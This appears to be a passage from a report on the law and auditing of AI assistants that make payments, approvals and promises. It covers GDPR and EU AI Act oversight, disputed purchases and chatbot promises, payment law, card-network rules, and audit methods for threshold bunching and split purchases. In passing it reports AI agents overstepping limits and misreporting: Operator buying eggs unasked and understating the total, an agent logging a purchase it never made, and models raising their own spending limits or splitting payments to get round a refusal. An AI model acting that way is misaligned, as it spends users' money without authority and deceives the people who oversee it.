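In the European Union, the law may require a person's involvement regardless of the employer's thresholds. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A salary change plainly has such an effect, a refusal of leave may well have one, and a meeting invitation ordinarily does not.

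There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis at work because an employee may not feel free to refuse. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data must meet stricter conditions, which affects assistants that handle sick leave.

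A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a manager has to click "approve". In their guidance, European data protection authorities call for meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the result. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision where a lender relied heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a pay recommendation that managers almost always follow. An employer would be in a stronger position if its records showed that managers read the evidence and sometimes changed the outcome.

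The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. In employment, these include AI intended for decisions on the terms of work, promotion or dismissal, for allocating tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring performance. An assistant that decides pay rises is therefore high-risk. One that copies an approved salary into payroll may be exempt because the task is narrow and procedural, unless it also profiles employees. A program that assigns shifts according to each worker's record would probably be high-risk, though one that finds a free hour for a meeting normally would not.

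Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires employers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to tell workers before using such a system. These requirements are stricter than those for a standing approval, which a person can set up with a single "yes".

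These duties will not apply to employment systems until 2 December 2027. The AI Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026, as the National Law Review reports. The Act's general application date stayed the same, except for provisions with their own dates, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The GDPR's rule on automated decisions already applies, so the delay does not allow an employer to let an assistant set pay on its own.

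High-risk systems already in use or on the market may be exempt from the new duties for longer, because Article 111(2) of the AI Act gives them a grace period that lasts until someone significantly changes their design. The amendment also clarifies which systems qualify, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An employer that buys a pay assistant in 2027 should therefore ask whether the supplier is relying on the grace period and which updates would end it.

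## Disputed purchases and promises, and who is bound by them

An assistant can spend money that its user never agreed to spend, or promise an outsider something that its operator never meant to offer. Few of the resulting disputes have reached court. Most of the law that would decide them predates the technology, and card networks have only recently begun to write rules for such purchases.

### Operator's egg purchase

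In February 2025, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, OpenAI's browser assistant, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He writes in *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025) that he gave Operator his address and logged it in to his grocery delivery services, where he had saved his credit cards.

Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart, a delivery service, and he left his computer. A few minutes later, his card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19 and paid another $18.24 in delivery, service and other charges, for a total of $31.43. It never asked him to confirm. When it reported the purchase, it gave the total as $19.68.

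OpenAI said that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, which required confirmation before any purchase. The company was still examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It promised to tighten confirmation requirements and better detect ambiguous requests.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* rests on this one article, but OpenAI's admission makes the case hard to doubt. A single case can prove that a failure is possible in a released product but can't show how often it happens. OpenAI's own test is better evidence of the frequency. In that test, Operator failed to ask in about 8% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI's admission didn't settle who should pay the $31.43.

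The case shows the weakness of relying on a spending cap alone. Fowler had asked Operator for a price, so any purchase exceeded his instructions, but a $50 cap on the card would have allowed this one. Operator could buy the eggs because the login he gave it for searching also gave it access to his saved cards.

### What Air Canada's chatbot promised

The best-known ruling on an assistant's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that excluded requests made after the trip.

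Moffatt paid full price for two flights, a total of 1,640.36 Canadian dollars, and applied well within the 90 days. The airline refused. One of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the linked page.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but that defence failed because it never produced them.

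The award was $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the tribunal calculated the reduced fares would have cost. Interest and fees brought it to $812.02. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision actually give a difference of $670.88. Two $10 errors in the tribunal's arithmetic cost Moffatt $20.)

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline was careless in making it, and that Moffatt's reasonable reliance on it caused a loss. The tribunal therefore did not decide that the chatbot had changed the airline's fare rules or made a contract on new terms. If Moffatt had read the linked page before buying the tickets, the claim would probably have failed for lack of reliance.

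This was a small claim, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. A company that submitted its contract terms and evidence of careful testing might do better.

### A chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan

A Chinese court reached the opposite result in January 2026. In June 2025, a user asked an AI app about university admissions, and the app gave a false campus address. When he challenged it, the app promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, City News Service reports.

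The court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot make a legally effective statement of intent, so the app's promise did not bind the company that ran it. Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, adds that the court ruled out treating the system as the company's agent or representative. Under the court's approach, a provider is liable for a wrong answer only if it was itself at fault, and clear warnings to users help its defence. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final.

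The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because both depend largely on whether the company took reasonable care. Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own fares to a customer who then bought tickets. The Chinese app was answering a question about someone else's university, and few people would take its offer of 100,000 yuan as company policy. A shop's refund assistant that promises a $40 refund is much closer to Air Canada's chatbot, but the Chinese court's reasoning would still make it harder to argue that the promise itself binds the shop.

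### Actual and apparent authority

Neither chatbot had its operator's permission to make deals. For an assistant that has permission, the nearest body of law is agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal, the person he acts for, has told or clearly allowed him to do. He has apparent authority when the principal's conduct gives an outsider good reason to believe he is authorized, even if he is not.

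Suppose a company tells its purchasing assistant to order up to $5,000 of goods at a time. For a year, the assistant sends orders from the purchasing department's address, and the company pays for all of them. Then the assistant orders $7,000 of packaging. It has no actual authority for that order, but the supplier has never heard of the $5,000 limit and has a year of paid orders to rely on. The company may well owe the full $7,000.

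The supplier's position would be much weaker if its contract required a manager's signature on orders above $5,000. It would also be weaker if this were the first order and the only evidence of the assistant's authority were its own message, because apparent authority has to come from something the principal did. An organisation that wants a limit to bind outsiders therefore has to tell them about it.

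To prevent this problem, a hard cap has to block the order before the assistant sends it. If the cap is only in the payment system, the supplier can still demand payment under the order it accepted, even if the company's card declines the $7,000 charge.

Agency law developed for people, and a court may reason differently about software. The tribunal in the Air Canada case avoided the issue by treating the chatbot as part of the website. But a company is unlikely to be released from a commitment because no person reviewed it. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* notes that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for American states, allows electronic agents to form contracts with each other even when no individual reviewed their actions or the terms. A 2024 United Nations model law applies the same principle to cross-border trade.

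Promises of time raise similar issues. Suppose an assistant writes from a consultant's email account that her report will be ready on 1 September, although she told it to ask before agreeing to any date. If her contract lets the parties set the date by email, the client can probably hold her to that date and to any penalty for lateness. Accepting an invitation to an ordinary meeting seldom creates a legal obligation, but a client who buys a plane ticket because of the assistant's reply might bring a claim like Moffatt's.

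### A $300 limit and a $420 purchase in US law

Agency law decides whether the buyer owes the seller. Payment law decides whether she can get her money back through her bank, and in the United States that depends on how she paid. A law-firm alert on Mondaq summarises the main rules:

| Payment | Law | When the payment binds the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card or transfer from a consumer's bank account | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E | The customer gave the assistant her credentials and has not told the bank that she withdraws its permission |
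| Consumer credit card | Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z | The assistant had actual, implied or apparent authority |
| Company payment order, or any wire transfer | Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), Article 4A | The bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

Suppose a user tells her assistant to buy an office chair for at most $300. The assistant buys one for $420, and the shop delivers it as ordered.

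If she paid by debit card, her bank will probably treat the whole $420 as authorised. She gave the assistant the means to pay, and under Regulation E it does not matter that the assistant went beyond what she intended, so she can't recover even the extra $120 from the bank as an unauthorised payment. If she had told the bank on Monday that the assistant was no longer allowed to use her account, and it bought the chair on Tuesday, she would have a good claim.

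The Mondaq alert calls this allocation of losses between customers and banks largely settled. In an article prepared partly with generative AI, another law firm, FBT Gibbons, calls it a gap that no regulator has addressed. Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one by a person without "actual authority" to make it, and the assistant had actual authority to buy a chair but not to pay $420 for one. FBT Gibbons still expects the customer to lose under current interpretation, so the two firms differ mainly over how stable that result is.

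A credit card gives her a better chance. She will probably fail if she claims that the purchase was unauthorised, since apparent authority is enough and the shop saw a valid card. But she can dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept, or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. She has an arguable case if she refuses the chair at the door, but a poor one if she uses it for a month and then complains about the price. When such a dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss, even though it sent the right chair.

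Article 4A matters more to companies. If a company's assistant sends a payment order for $420 and it passes the agreed security checks, the order binds the company even if nobody authorised it. The same would be true if an assistant with a $300,000 limit sent $420,000. The company would be in a much stronger position if the agreed procedure required the bank to telephone a named person about any order above the limit, because a bank that skipped the call would not have followed the procedure. The company could not make that argument if the limit existed only in the assistant's settings.

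None of these protections helps if the assistant pays in a stablecoin, a digital currency tied to the value of ordinary money. FBT Gibbons gives the example of x402, a Coinbase system that lets software pay on websites with no person involved. Payments settle at once and the buyer has no right to reverse them, so any refund depends on the shop's goodwill. Users should therefore be able to restrict which payment methods the assistant can use.

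### Claims against the assistant's provider

The user may also have a claim against the company that provides the assistant, either for breach of contract or because the assistant exceeded the authority she gave it. American payment statutes don't cover this relationship, so courts would have to apply general principles case by case. According to the Mondaq alert, the answer will probably depend on what the user said, what the assistant understood and what records exist.

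The $300 limit makes the chair an easy case, at least if the provider kept a record of the limit. The alert describes a harder case, in which an assistant books a flight within every limit the user set but leaves her one hour to clear customs, recheck her bags and catch a connection. The user could argue that a usable ticket was an unstated condition, since nobody can list all such conditions beforehand. The provider could answer that she should have set a minimum connection time.

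Even if she proves a breach, the amount she can claim depends on whether she keeps the chair. If she keeps it, she has spent $120 more than she wanted but owns a chair that may be worth $420, so the provider could argue that she has lost nothing. If the shop takes the chair back and charges $40 for collection, her loss is clearly $40. Few people will sue over either sum, so the refund policies of the shop, the card issuer and the provider matter more than the legal claim.

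### Authentication in Europe

European payment law gives more weight to how the customer approved the payment. Under PSD2, the European Union's second Payment Services Directive, many electronic payments need strong customer authentication, such as a fingerprint on a registered phone. Mekkaoui explains in *Chargebacks* that once a customer has authenticated a payment, liability for fraud passes from the merchant to the card issuer. This helps merchants little when a genuine customer authenticates a payment, receives the goods and then disputes the payment. The issuer must then judge the customer's intent from evidence such as earlier purchases and proof of delivery.

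For the chair, much would depend on what she authenticated. If the assistant showed her a checkout page for €420 and she approved it with her fingerprint, she could hardly claim fraud on the grounds that she had meant to spend €300. If she authenticated an instruction to spend up to €300 and the assistant then paid €420, she could argue that she never consented to the larger payment. Visa reports that its European trials linked each agent payment to a verified user and that user's explicit instruction, which would make the mismatch easier to prove.

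Authentication can also stop an assistant's purchases by accident. According to FBT Gibbons, the standard online check looks for signs of a person, such as typing rhythm. When it detects a program in a data centre instead, it asks for a passcode that the assistant can't receive, and the purchase fails. This prevents some unwanted purchases, but also blocks ones the user wanted.

Britain has similar authentication rules, and its Financial Conduct Authority said in March 2026 that it would consider whether agent payments need new regulation, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026).

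### What the card networks now record

In any of these disputes, the bank needs to know what the user allowed. It often sees only the payment, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) notes. Banks also worry that a user's intent may get lost in conversation, according to PPC Land. A request like "find me something decent for about $300" doesn't record what the user agreed to as clearly as a click on "buy" does.

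Visa added explicit rules on agent purchases in April 2026. A company that offers such purchases must register with Visa, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records. Under the two checks Visa describes, the assistant's request for a payment credential must match the user's authenticated instruction, and the merchant's charge must match that request. If an assistant has a recorded limit of $300, its request for $420 should fail the first check.

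Both comparisons depend on an accurate record. If the user says "three hundred" and the software records $450, the chair passes both. The flight with the short connection would pass too, because the user never set a minimum connection time. TinyFish, a vendor, makes a similar point about an assistant that books the wrong flight within its spending limit. The existing rules preserve a record of what the network processed, but a dispute may also require evidence of how the assistant interpreted the request and why it chose that option.

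TinyFish also reports that Visa's rules require companies to keep order confirmations for 120 days. That is long enough for a single purchase such as a chair, but a subscription that an assistant buys in January may renew the following January, well after the 120 days end. The user should keep her own copy in case she needs to dispute a renewal she never agreed to.

Mastercard, by contrast, did not mention agents in its public transaction rules when FBT Gibbons published its article, and was governing them through separate product programmes. In March 2026 it developed Verifiable Intent with Google. AlgeriaTech, a weak source, describes Verifiable Intent as a tamper-resistant record of the consumer's identity and original instructions, and of the outcome. The signed mandates in Google's payments protocol serve the same purpose.

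Standing approvals for repeat purchases are less settled. On 1 September 2026, EMVCo, a technical body owned by six card companies, published a draft framework for agent payments. The draft covers recurring purchases but imposes no requirements yet. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* explains that merchants need to know whether a later purchase still falls within the original permission. For example, if a $20 monthly subscription rises to $35, someone has to decide whether the user's consent covers the new price.

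A company that follows the network rules avoids network fines but can still face claims from customers. The rules also don't fit well with consumer law. According to Stinson's *Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti Examine Compliance Challenges in New Agentic Payments Framework* (2026), Visa treats the agent's provider as an intermediary, while most consumer rules assume that the merchant deals with the consumer directly. For example, a merchant might have to show the buyer its refund terms even though only a program visits its checkout page.

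### The Legal Context Protocol

Under the Legal Context Protocol, which the American Arbitration Association and the company Integra Ledger launched in June 2026, an assistant retrieves the merchant's terms before it commits and checks them against a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. The payment record includes the fingerprint, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. If the shop later claims that the chair was not returnable, the buyer can compute the fingerprint of her copy, which promises returns within 30 days, and compare it with the one in the payment record.

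The American Arbitration Association states that the protocol only proves what an agreement's terms were, and does not make the agreement enforceable or act as a checkpoint that blocks deals. PYMNTS reports that the protocol halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off, but the association's account is more reliable because it is one of the protocol's stewards. A company that wants such a pause has to build it outside the protocol.

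The draft Legal Context Protocol mainly covers the deal between the assistant and the merchant. It can show that the assistant accepted a $420 price and a no-returns rule, but a separate record has to show that the user allowed only $300. Under *Level 1*, the simplest version, an assistant accepts the terms by finding them and going ahead, without a signature or fingerprint. This could weaken the user's position, because her assistant could commit her to a no-returns rule she has never seen.

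### Banks' warnings and a card issuer's promise

In September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America and other banks called for stronger safeguards on AI shopping. According to ConsumerAffairs, relaying a Reuters report, they are concerned that assistants may type card details directly into websites, steer shoppers towards payment methods with weaker protection, and leave them unsure whom to contact when something goes wrong. ConsumerAffairs advises shoppers to keep a record of the instructions they gave, the spending limits they set and the purchases they approved. Banks have an interest here because they handle the complaints, but the advice is sound under any of the payment rules.

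Aaron Painter, who runs an identity-verification company, told Kiplinger that banks regard a purchase by an authorised assistant as the user's responsibility. He suggests giving the assistant its own bank account with a small balance. This limits the loss, although debit payments would have weaker protection than credit card payments.

American Express has promised to cover some of these losses itself. Kiplinger describes it as the only card provider to offer such protection, but American Express' *The next generation of commerce* puts the cover "in the future" and attaches conditions:

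- The card must be a US credit card from American Express.
- The agent must be registered with the company and use its developer kit.
- The agent must have sent American Express a purchase intent that the customer authenticated.
- The purchase must deviate from that intent.
- The customer must first try to return the goods, where that is possible.

The $420 chair would seem to qualify if the authenticated intent stated a maximum of $300. If the shop refused a return, American Express would cover the full price. If the shop accepted the return but charged $40 for collection, that fee might count as a reasonable additional cost. A request for the "best" chair might not qualify, because nobody can verify whether the assistant found it.

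Fowler's egg purchase would probably not have qualified either. He had asked for a price, so he had no purchase intent to authenticate. The promise therefore offers better cover when an assistant buys the wrong thing than when it was not supposed to buy anything.

Gebb, an American Express executive, told Fortune (2026) that agents will improve and that confident customers will bring the network more business. The company also expects fewer disputes because it will verify both the customer and the agent. Its willingness to pay is some evidence that it expects the losses to be manageable, but it has reserved the right to change the terms at any time.

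### Who should bear the loss

The argument for leaving the loss with the user is that she chose the assistant, gave it the means to pay and benefits from the time it saves. She can set a lower spending limit or ask to confirm every purchase. If others always covered the loss, she would have little reason to give clear instructions, and some people would use the assistant as an excuse to return things they regretted buying. Some retailers already take this view. PYMNTS reports that Target treats an agent's choices as the customer's own.

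The weakness of this argument is that even a careful user can lose money. Someone who clearly states a $300 limit can't inspect the software that ignores it, and checking every purchase herself would defeat the purpose of having an assistant.

The provider can fix the software and spread the cost of errors. Suppose an assistant makes 100,000 purchases a month, 0.5% of them break a recorded instruction, and each of those costs $60 after returns. The total is $30,000 a month, or 30 cents a purchase. A provider that has to pay this has a reason to spend up to the same amount on preventing the errors. If users pay instead, 500 people each lose $60, and none of them can improve the product. However, a provider worried about liability might make its assistant ask about everything, which could lead to approval fatigue.

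Merchants are often the easiest party to recover money from, since a card dispute takes it back from them. They profit from the sale and can reduce disputes by accepting returns and stating their terms clearly. But the shop that sold the chair never saw the $300 limit and did nothing wrong. The Mondaq alert notes that merchants with many disputed charges risk penalties or the loss of card processing. Large merchants can shift the risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones often lack the bargaining power.

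The case for charging the provider is strongest when a purchase exceeds a recorded limit, because the provider had the figure and controlled the code that could have stopped the payment. That covers the $420 chair and a purchase like Fowler's, where the user asked only for information. The user should bear the loss when she asked for something "nice" and simply dislikes it. The merchant should bear it when its checkout page hid a charge or misdescribed the goods. The flight with the impossible connection is less clear, but a human travel agent who booked it would probably have to put it right. That seems a reasonable standard for software sold to do the same job.

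Companies that use purchasing assistants can settle much of this beforehand by contract. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* suggests they check who is responsible if an agent exceeds its instructions or someone tampers with it, and whether they can get the agent's logs in a dispute. The logs are particularly important because the provider usually holds them, and a company that claims its assistant ignored a $5,000 limit may need them to prove that the limit existed.

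## How audits find approvals that exceed what was intended

Logs matter just as much when an assistant has obeyed every limit. Forty payments can each be within the rules and still total more than anyone meant to allow. No single payment will look wrong, so an auditor has to group the payments and add them up.

### Forty claims of $749

An expense assistant with a $750 review threshold could approve forty claims of $749 in a month, and the organisation would pay $29,960 without a person looking at any of the claims. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong and the organisation loses half the value of a wrong claim, the expected loss would be about $300.

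If the errors are independent, the actual loss will probably be small too. There is a 45% chance that all forty claims are sound, and less than a 1% chance that four or more are wrong, which would cost about $1,500 or more. But all forty approvals may depend on one rule. If the assistant has misread "client dinners" as including staff parties, and all forty claims are for staff parties, the organisation loses $14,980. If the chance of that misreading is 2%, the expected loss is still about $300, so it is a poor guide to the worst case.

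A cumulative limit reduces the damage. If the assistant can approve only $3,000 a week by itself, it can pass four of these claims a week. An auditor who checks after four weeks would find at most 16 wrong claims, which cost $5,992 in total.

Reading a few claims at random is also a good way to find a shared error. If all forty claims are wrong, a careful auditor will find the error in the first one she reads. If the misreading affects ten of the forty, five random claims have a 78% chance of including at least one of them, and ten have a 96% chance. Scattered errors are much harder to find this way. At a 2% error rate, five claims have only about a 10% chance of including a wrong one.

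### How small approvals add up

Repetition is only one of the ways in which permitted actions can exceed what anyone intended. Each way leaves its own traces in the records:

| Cause | Example with a $750 threshold | Signature in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Forty claims of $749 | Many approvals of one kind, with a high monthly total |
| Splitting | A $1,400 order for desks, entered as two of $700 | Payments to one payee close together, often with one invoice or delivery |
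| Small recurring charges | A $60 monthly subscription that runs for two years, or $1,440 | The same payee and amount at regular intervals, with one approval or none |
| Several assistants on one budget | Five assistants that may each spend $3,000 a week from a weekly budget of $10,000 | Every assistant within its own limit, but a combined total above the budget |
| Currency or tax left out | A €700 invoice, which costs $770 at $1.10 to the euro | Payments that exceed the approved amounts by a constant ratio |
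| A standing approval that outlives its purpose | $300 of catering a week for a project that ended 26 weeks ago, or $7,800 | Payments dated after the project closed, all linked to the old approval |

People usually split a commitment on purpose, to keep each part below a threshold, but an assistant that processes an invoice line by line could split one by accident. The shared-budget problem should not arise if every assistant reserves money from the same ledger, so an auditor who finds it should look for an assistant that bypasses the ledger.

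Recurring charges are easy to miss because each one is small. *The Biggest Risk in Agentic Commerce Is Unauthorized Autonomous Spend* (Jamison, 2026) describes a company with a $20 review threshold. Jamison argues that even a person who approves charges carelessly would notice an $8.99 Netflix or $11.99 Spotify charge on a company card, but an AI approver would approve both unless told to check the type of merchant. The two charges cost about $252 a year, or $25,200 across 100 cards. Jamison offers no data, and he runs a company that sells spending controls. A rule that only compares amounts would miss the Netflix charge, but a language model that reads the merchant's name might well question it.

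Auditors find the same pattern in human purchasing. USPS OIG's *Postal Regulatory Commission Purchase Card Expenses* (2026), an inspector general's audit of a small US agency, examined 252 of the agency's 588 card purchases and found recurring monthly payments that a contract might replace. The agency agreed to review them. A contract has a total value and an end date, so an approver can judge the whole commitment.

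Permissions can also outlast the reason for them. The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) blocks its purchase cards at merchants outside a standard list of categories, but cardholders can ask to add others. NARA OIG's *Audit of NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025) checked 24 purchases from added categories and found too little justification for 19. An added category stays open until someone removes it, and the agency had no process for deciding when to do so. Similarly, an AI assistant that gets access to a food supplier for one event could keep it for years.

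### Contracts just below a threshold

Economists have counted contracts at each value to study how human buyers respond to thresholds. They look for bunching, an unusually large number of contracts just below a threshold, often with a gap just above it.

*Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) studies a Czech reform that introduced new contract-value thresholds in July 2006. Officials could choose which firms to invite to bid on contracts below the thresholds, as long as they invited at least five. The paper reports that contracts bunched just below the thresholds in construction and services, and to a lesser degree in goods.

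*Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, an earlier draft by Palguta and Pertold (2015), describes the study design in detail, though its figures may differ from the published ones. It covers more than 45,000 contracts worth about $52 billion from 2005 to 2010. After the reform, the number of contracts in the band of about $12,500 just below the threshold rose by 156% for construction, 113% for goods and 182% for services. The draft estimates that officials manipulated the value of about 11% of the contracts they awarded under the new procedure.

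The comparison with earlier years matters because contracts may cluster at certain values for innocent reasons. Palguta and Pertold also checked whether the construction spike moved with inflation between 2007 and 2010. It stayed at the legal threshold, so it probably didn't come from a kind of project that happened to cost that much. Manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to a firm with hidden owners. This is indirect evidence of favouritism, since the data can't show why any particular official chose a value.

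Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, studied about 120,000 Colombian national government contracts from 2018 to early 2024. Colombian buyers must hold an auction for every contract, and contracts above a threshold require a more complicated auction. The threshold depends on an agency's budget, so the economists could compare agencies of similar size that faced different thresholds. In 2019, for example, the threshold was $7,112 for the smallest agencies and about $11,000 for slightly larger ones.

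Around the lower threshold, the excess of contracts just below it equalled 60% of the comparison group's contracts in that range, and the shortfall just above it equalled 57%. The near match suggests that officials mostly lowered their estimates to move contracts below the threshold, because splitting purchases would have increased the number of contracts. For example, an official with a $7,250 purchase would enter $6,900 instead of dividing it into two smaller contracts.

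An auditor can use this distinction with a simple count. In the invented figures below, the expected numbers come from the year before the assistant arrived:

| Claim value | Expected claims | Actual claims |
|---|---|---|
| $650 to $699.99 | 50 | 51 |
| $700 to $749.99 | 45 | 85 |
| $750 to $799.99 | 40 | 15 |

There are 40 more claims than expected just below the threshold and 25 fewer just above it. Employees may have trimmed 25 claims to avoid review, but that would leave 15 of the extra claims unexplained. The obvious next check is whether those 15 are parts of larger claims.

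Bunching doesn't prove waste. In Colombia, manipulation around the lower threshold did almost no harm to the number of bids, the time that contracts took or the range of winners, and it seems to have reduced prices. That study is a working paper with several checks still to come. Its result differs from that of the Czech study, in which officials who got below the threshold could choose the bidders. Colombian officials still had to hold an open auction, so the harm depends on which safeguards remain below the threshold. No person checks a claim below an assistant's review threshold, so the Czech result is probably more relevant.

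### Split purchases in government audits

Audits of government purchase cards look for split purchases, where one purchase is divided into payments that each fall below the cardholder's limit. At NARA, one cardholder with a $5,000 limit paid the same merchant $3,209.77 and, one minute later, $2,584.94. Both payments, totaling $5,794.71, were for a single truck shipment from two places in Los Angeles, on one requisition and one invoice. The agency had therefore made one commitment above the limit, though the cardholder may have thought of it as two collections. A 2019 audit had already told NARA to watch for split purchases, but the agency had not carried out that recommendation by August 2025.

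An older audit of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) found that 37 of 130 sampled purchases had been split to get around a spending limit, according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. One cardholder bought 16 hospital bed cables for about $2,900, just under a $3,000 limit, and bought 16 more at the same price 22 minutes later. More recently, the Municipality of Anchorage's *2024 Municipal Procurement Card Review* (2026) reports several transactions that staff had split to get around a cardholder's limit.

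A computer search covers far more purchases but proves less about each one. VA OIG's *Fiscal Year 2023 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2024) describes a search of 6.5 million purchases worth $5.5 billion. The search flagged payments on the same card on the same day that together exceeded $10,000, and found 12,144 potential splits worth over $188 million, or 3.4% of the spending. The team didn't examine individual cases, so an unknown share may be legitimate. The rule would also miss a purchase split over two days or between two cardholders.

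Such counts depend heavily on the search rule. VA OIG's *FY 2017 Risk Assessment of VA's Charge Card Program* (2018) put potential splits at 12.4% and potential duplicates at 26.7% of all card transactions, and it is unlikely that all of these were errors. For 2019, FEDweek reports some 226,000 potential splits worth over $560 million, apparently from a search that also matched the merchant. The fall to 12,144 by 2023 therefore doesn't show that splitting became rarer. Comparing one year with another requires running the same rule on both.

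Most split purchases may also be shortcuts rather than theft. GAO's *Government Purchase Cards*, a review across the federal government, found little evidence of potential fraud in small purchases but did find problems with documentation.

### What may not carry over to software

Palguta and Pertold write that an official may keep a contract below a threshold to save the organisation administrative costs, to save personal effort, or to steer the contract to an ally. The last two reasons don't apply to an assistant, but they do apply to the people around it. An employee or supplier who knows about the $750 threshold can claim or charge $749. An assistant may also split a payment to finish its task after a refusal. Models in OpenAI's tests sometimes looked for ways around a barrier.

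Ordinary prices can produce the same pattern. Shops often charge $749, so purchases will cluster just below a $750 threshold even if nobody is avoiding review. An organisation could copy the Colombian design and give two similar departments thresholds of $700 and $750. If the clusters appear at $699 in one department and $749 in the other, the threshold is the likely cause.

Timing is weaker evidence that purchases are related when software makes them. Two purchases one minute apart look suspicious on a person's card, but an assistant may make fifty unrelated purchases in that minute, so the auditor has to rely more on a shared invoice, delivery address or purpose. An assistant's log can also include the user's original request. If the request was "order desks for the new office" and two orders followed from it, the auditor can connect them without guessing at anyone's intentions.

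Nobody seems to have published a count of AI assistants' payments around a threshold, so it is unclear whether they bunch there more or less than people's payments do.

### An audit step by step

The steps below apply to an expense or purchasing assistant. Most would also work for an assistant that commits staff time, if the auditor counts hours as well as money.

1. **Compare the written authority with the configured limits.** The auditor lists every assistant, card, payment token and standing approval, including those that nobody uses, and compares each setting with the delegation of authority. A policy might allow $750 including tax while the software compares the price before tax. The list needs closing dates too. NARA could not document when the accounts behind seven of the sampled purchases had closed, because the bank's system didn't record the date.

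2. **Test values at and around each limit.** In a copy of the system that can't pay anyone, the auditor submits claims for $749.99, $750.00 and $750.01. "Below $750" and "up to $750" give different results for the middle one. The cases that test confirmations near a limit, such as tax and monthly charges, work here too, and she adds two requests at the same instant.

3. **Sample below the threshold as well as above it.** GAO's *Purchase Card Audit Guide* covers both statistical samples and data mining, which picks out suspicious purchases. A random sample gives an error rate, and about 150 random claims without an error would show that the rate is probably below 2%. Suspicious purchases are more likely to contain errors, but they can't give a rate for the whole. NARA's auditors chose 49 high-risk purchases out of 11,153 and found 20 breaches of card policy, which doesn't mean that two in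 five of the agency's purchases broke the rules.

4. **Total the payments by payee and period.** The auditor does the same by claimant, budget and purpose, across all the assistants. To find splits, she can start with the rule that Ivars and Olave Cruz used. It groups contracts from the same buyer if they are of the same type, fall within seven days, differ by less than seven days in duration and have values within 30% of each other. They call the rule naive, because a sophisticated official could vary the values or spread them over the year.

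5. **Examine who changed the limits.** IACRC's *Red Flag*, a guide for corruption investigators, describes officials who raise the limit for contracts without competition from $50,000 to $100,000. Limits on software can change and change back. If someone raises an assistant's limit from $750 to $5,000 on Friday and restores it on Monday, the settings look correct on Tuesday. The auditor therefore needs the full history of changes, and should read every payment from that weekend. She should also check whether the assistant can make such changes, since most of the models that Breckenridge and colleagues tested raised their own limit at least once.

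6. **Replay past cases after each update to the model or the policy.** Suppose the new version handles 500 old claims in a test copy and approves 12 that the old version sent for review. A person reads those 12. Each claim has to go through more than once, and with the policy that should now apply. A comparison of versions can't find mistakes that both make, so the set should include claims whose correct outcome people have already established.

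7. **Reconcile the logs with the payments in both directions.** A payment without an approval suggests that the assistant has another route to the money. An approval without a payment may mean that the assistant recorded a purchase it never made, as the Vendo agent did. The auditor also compares the amounts. In Colombia, 13% of contracts under the simplest kind of auction ended up costing more than the estimate that had qualified them for it.

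The last step requires records that connect each payment with the request behind it. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, treats this accounting as a separate stage after authorisation and execution. It lists "misuse under valid authorization" among the main problems of such systems, and describes rate limits and cumulative spending bounds as policies that depend on past payments.

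A payment can match its approval even if the goods never arrived. In 11 cases, NARA could not adequately document that it had received and accepted the goods. When an assistant makes a purchase, someone else should confirm the delivery.

### Guidance from audit and government bodies

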